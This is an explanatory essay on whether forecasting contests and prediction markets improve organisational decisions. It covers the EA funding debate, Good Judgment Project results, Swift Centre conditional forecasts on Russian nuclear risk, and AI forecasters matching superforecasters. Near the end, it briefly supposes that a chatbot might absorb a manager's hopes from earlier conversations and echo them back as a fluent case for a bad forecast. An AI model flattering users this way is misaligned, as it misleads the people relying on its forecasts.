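In April 2026, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* extended the argument from companies to charities. It estimates that funders connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author could not find a decision that this spending had demonstrably improved. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and pointed out that he would gain status if forecasting proved useful.

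The post made forecasters defend their record in public, which they seldom have to do. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group he founded with Tetlock and others, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. His most specific public example was a tournament on risks to human survival. Its forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, later cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks. The chief executive says he was told that the tournament played a part in the decision.

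This is a real decision with a public record, but Coefficient Giving was unusually receptive to forecasts. It had commissioned research from the institute and had a forecasting fund, which, according to one commenter, gave out $15.9 million in 2025 and had recently closed. A funder that already pays for forecasts is much more likely to act on one than the head of sales at a lubricant company.

The chief executive's other public examples are mostly citations in newspapers and policy reports. They show that people read the institute's work, but not what anyone did differently because of it. He says his strongest evidence is confidential, including advice to senior US national security officials and work that influenced how AI companies plan to handle dangerous capabilities in their models. One commenter doubted that the companies would have behaved differently without that work.

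Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation, and it applies to companies too. A firm that cancelled a product because of its internal market would have little reason to tell its competitors. But readers can't check confidential examples. The institute also depends on grants, so its chief executive has an obvious interest in the examples being good. He was open about this conflict and conceded that the field's impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

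A staff member at Founders Pledge, which has funded forecasting projects, thought it was too early to demand results. But the same person, who is also a superforecaster, doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63 per cent and one of 65 per cent, and thought that spending more on precision was probably not worthwhile. A member of the Swift Centre said the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. This would be a good example for Story's side, but it too came without details.

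The chief executive expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If that happens, an employer would no longer need to find 100 keen volunteers to forecast questions that anyone could research. But it would still need its staff, or their documents, to find out that testing was three weeks behind, and someone in charge would still have to want the answer.

A randomised trial could test whether forecasts change decisions without relying on the memories of people who sell forecasts. Researchers would give forecasts to some decision-makers and not to others, then compare the two groups' decisions. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote in the forum debate that she knew of no such trial but was working on one. She co-founded the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. She declared this as a conflict of interest,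 though she isn't paid for the work.

Vivalt doesn't appear to have published any results from the trial. Her existing research with Stefano DellaVigna is about the accuracy of forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people tended to overestimate how well the treatments would work, although their average forecast was still a good guide to which ones would work best.

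## What forecasting contests reveal about people, and what Story would do instead

DellaVigna and Vivalt's results mostly describe the forecasters. Story's third reason is that a company's contest will also mostly produce information about its forecasters. His main example is the Good Judgment Project, which he calls "a study of people". In his view, it discovered that some people are consistently accurate and that certain techniques improve accuracy. He hasn't heard anyone mention the forecasts themselves since, except in anecdotes about the people who made them.

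### What the Good Judgment Project found

IARPA wanted to compare ways of forecasting, so it funded five university-led groups to compete from 2011. Each group built its own platform and put the same questions to its own forecasters, usually about events a few weeks or months away (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021). One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83 per cent were men and 57 per cent had postgraduate training, so they were not much like an ordinary workforce.

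The project ran experiments on these volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported that three things improved accuracy: training in probability, working in teams, and "tracking", which meant putting the best forecasters together. The first two findings are now in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* argues that the original analysis failed to control for differences in how the scores arose. (If one group happened to answer more of the easy questions, for instance, its scores would look better without any gain in skill.)

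The evidence that some people are consistently accurate is stronger. Each year the project moved its top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams. They stayed accurate two years running, across hundreds of questions, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. If they had only been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Working in elite teams may explain some of their accuracy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams shared more news and asked their teammates more questions than other forecasters did.

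The project also produced good forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that they beat the simple average of the crowd, and IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after two years, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. But IARPA was paying to find out how to forecast, so it is not very surprising that people remember the methods. Researchers who assign volunteers to different kinds of training will mostly learn about volunteers and training. Ford's market produced a weekly sales forecast that the company could use without knowing which employees were good at forecasting. Story's third reason is a fair description of the project he worked on, but a weaker prediction about a company that sets out to forecast its own sales.

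### When Story would run a contest

Story's first exception, for subjects on which people lie or get carried away, could apply well beyond disease outbreaks, because plenty of people in ordinary firms have reasons to lie. A project manager whose bonus depends on a March launch may keep promising March long after the team has stopped believing it. By Story's reasoning, this company should consider a forecasting contest. It would not have to settle for a loosely related question, because the launch date is what senior managers want to know.

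The contest could work without making the project manager honest, as long as a software tester could forecast a delay without the manager finding out who had done it. That is difficult in a team of six, where everyone can guess who bet on a delay. Scoring also took time to correct sincere optimism at Google. Still, corporate markets are often about late projects, so the exception may cover more of these markets than Story seems to intend.

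His second exception is finding people to consult later, and his example again comes from the pandemic. While British politicians were telling journalists that the health minister was deluded to expect a COVID vaccine soon, Story's friend Jonny Kitson, a superforecaster, was telling people to plan for one to arrive shortly. Story says that forecasters were also ahead of official advice on masks and airborne transmission. Most of these useful views appeared on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefing documents rather than on the official forecasting platforms.

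Story's first exception recommends scoring forecasts in a pandemic, but the forecasts he found most useful during COVID were mostly unscored. Nobody kept a tally in the group chats, so we can't know how many confident early opinions were wrong. Schwarz, by contrast, writes in Asterisk that he learned about COVID from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

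Story compares forecasting contests to medieval jousting and the ancient Olympics. A man who could beat the best wrestlers in Athens would probably be useful in a battle, but he shouldn't fight the Spartans unarmed, naked and oiled. The comparison depends on skill carrying over from the contest to the real work. Superforecasters stayed accurate across many topics, but every question had a date and a definite answer. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they give better advice on what to do about North Korea.

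A company also needs a lot of questions to find its best forecasters. Suppose one employee's Brier score is better than a colleague's by 0.03 in the long run, but on any single question the gap typically varies by 0.2 in either direction. Over 20 questions, luck would typically shift the average gap by about 0.045, so the worse forecaster could easily finish ahead. Reducing that shift to 0.015 would take nearly 180 questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) drew on 199 questions over two years, but a firm that asked 20 a year would need about nine years to reach 180.

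### The Swift Centre's method

The Swift Centre avoids this wait by recruiting people who have already proved themselves elsewhere. Its panel breaks one large topic into smaller questions and gives written reasons for its answers. Story says the Centre emphasizes conditional questions, to match the choices decision-makers face. The panels are typically small; the one for UnHerd's *Will Putin use WMDs* (2022) had fifteen forecasters.

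The centre's report on Russian nuclear weapons, which UnHerd (2022) published in October, shows what a client might receive. The main question was whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. The panel's median forecast was 9 per cent, with individual forecasts from 5 to 20 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, 9 per cent is about 1.3 per cent every 30 days. The centre used this as a baseline and asked how the risk would change after particular events.

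| Event | Chance of the event | Chance of a detonation in the next 30 days if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine retakes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Ukraine retakes Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
| Ukraine retakes Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% |
| Ukraine retakes Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| Russia loses all of Kherson and Zaporizhia regions | 31% | 3.2% |
| Russia loses all of Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% | 1.2% |
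| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 2% |

A minister would learn much more from these figures than from the 9 per cent alone. The forecasters thought the risk would rise sharply if Ukraine retook Melitopol or Chaplynka, but hardly at all if it retook Mariupol. They reasoned in their comments that by the time Mariupol fell, Russia would probably either have used a nuclear weapon already or have lost the war. They also wrote that a detonation would be less likely once Putin had gone, which is inconsistent with their figure of 2 per cent, because that is above the baseline.

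Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and Ukraine retook none of the four cities by the deadline of 1 April 2023. The panel's Brier score on the cities was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50 per cent each time. All four forecasts depended on the same Ukrainian advance, so this was more like one mistake than four. Story wants to combine the accountability of a tournament with the usefulness of a private briefing, but the most useful forecasts here, those in the right-hand column, can't be scored because the events they were conditional on never happened.

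About three weeks later, the panel had cut its main forecast to 4 per cent. For the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, the forecasters suggested events that might follow a detonation, and the centre refined these into 14 questions. If there was a detonation, the panel put the chance of a NATO country entering Ukraine to fight within 90 days at 58 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if there wasn't. Individual forecasts ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. With a range that wide, a reader probably learns more from the forecasters' reasons than from the average. Such disagreements were part of the purpose when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) brought experts and skilled forecasters together to judge the risk of escalation in hypothetical crises.

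The method deals well with several of Story's five reasons. The centre has no players to entertain, so it can ask a cluster of questions about one problem. It doesn't need volunteers from the client's staff. It has already chosen its panel, so the client pays to learn about Russia rather than about the forecasters. But the centre depends on tournaments that other people have paid for. If every organisation took Story's advice, public contests would have to supply all the talent.

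The improvement is smaller on unasked questions. The second report discussed the danger that Russia would blow up the Kakhovka dam, although none of the 14 questions mentioned it, and an explosion destroyed the dam the following June. Written comments can contain this kind of warning, but a market price can't. However, President Zelensky had already publicly warned of the danger, and somebody still had to choose Russia as the topic.

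It is hard to judge what a report costs. The centre had received $2 million from the Future Fund, a charitable funder, by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, but the price of a report can't be worked out from that. An outside panel also can't know that a client's testing is three weeks behind, so the method suits wars and pandemics better than product launches.

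Neither of the Swift Centre's nuclear reports mentions a decision that it changed. Samotsvety (2022) added a note to its own nuclear estimates saying that they seemed out of date and directing readers to the centre's, but this shows only that other forecasters were interested. The centre's work for a British minister's team may have had more effect, but no details are public. On the public evidence, the centre is open to the complaint that Story made about forecasting in his tweet.

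Siegel, the prediction market supplier whose clients ignored accurate forecasts, now uses a similar remedy. His team analyses a few plausible futures, the factors that separate them and the points at which leaders must decide, and keeps the forecasts in that analysis up to date. Regular updates would have helped with the nuclear question, because the panel's estimate of the risk halved within three weeks of the first report.

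Siegel concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem of leaders who don't want to listen, but he thinks it makes a forecast more awkward to ignore. He also wants research into ways for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. In the supplier example, management would promise to cancel the backup if the estimate fell below 20 per cent. A manager who fears losing control may refuse, but at least the refusal would come before anyone had paid for the forecast.

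### What AI forecasters change

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. One source of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 50. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097 on the scale used earlier.

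The human scores date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work and update as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its criticism is reasonable.

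A newer comparison avoids the problem by having people and machines answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Choosing a good system still matters, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

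Companies should be more cautious about their own private questions. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price in a public prediction market. *The copier line* found that none of 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten the price they saw. A company asking whether its product will ship in March has no public market price to show a forecaster. The AI systems also did well on ForecastBench's other questions, which suggests that they aren't simply copying. But those questions come from economic and similar data and don't resemble a product launch.

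Automated forecasts largely remove Story's objection about cost. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7 per cent. A rival system's estimate was 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 per cent, though their agreement doesn't make them right. At $8 each, $100,000 would buy 12,500 forecasts. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

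The objection about participation no longer holds either, at least for questions that don't depend on what only the staff know. The case for using a contest to find talent is also weaker, because a firm can buy a good general AI forecaster for the price of lunch. The hedge fund Bridgewater has built its own system, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench.

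Narrow questions are less of a problem with AI systems, because nobody has to hold their interest or refund their bets. A manager can ask what sales would be under strategy A and under strategy B. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They also want to know whether AI can separate cause from correlation, and are testing this with a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers, unlike companies, can go back to an earlier point, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

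AI may also make it easier to find questions nobody has asked. Someone can ask an AI system for the main risks to a project and then for the probability of each, and some forecasting systems already write their own sub-questions. But Schwarz tells Collier in *Behind the scenes* that writing good questions remains a major bottleneck, even for research on AI forecasting. He thinks a question is good if further research keeps changing a forecaster's mind about it.

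Schwarz also doubts that people want just a probability. In Asterisk he bets that readers who compare Polymarket's prices with an answer from the chatbot Claude will prefer Claude's, "even if it is less accurate". A chatbot can discuss questions that no market could settle, explain the history and help plan a response. That kind of help is close to what Story says leaders want when they ask how worried to be about North Korea. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, and he presents this preference as a bet rather than a finding.

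If he is right, the preference is also dangerous. A fluent explanation may persuade a manager to trust a bad forecast, and a chatbot that picks up the manager's hopes from earlier conversations may repeat them. The project manager who insists on a March launch could then get a well-written case for March from the chatbot. A company can reduce this risk by scoring the system on questions with known answers, as it would score a person.

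Staff may also lose out when forecasting is automated. Harford compares it to having an AI write an essay, because the person who requested it misses the thinking that goes into drafting. Planning exercises can be valuable because they make experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Story's third reason treats a contest's benefits to its participants as a by-product, but for some organisations those benefits may be worth more than the forecasts.

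Cheap forecasts help least with leaders who won't act on them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) suspects that the real challenge is now working out how to use accurate forecasts. He works with an AI forecasting company and hopes detailed answers about alternatives will help. Alexander expects people to accept a figure like 11 per cent more readily from a machine than from a person, but doubts politicians will make much better decisions as a result.

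Alexander found the same resistance in himself. Two AI systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent, while his own movement was putting money and effort into getting one. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and kept his hopes for the treaty. He may be right, since their record comes mostly from shorter-term and more ordinary questions, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.
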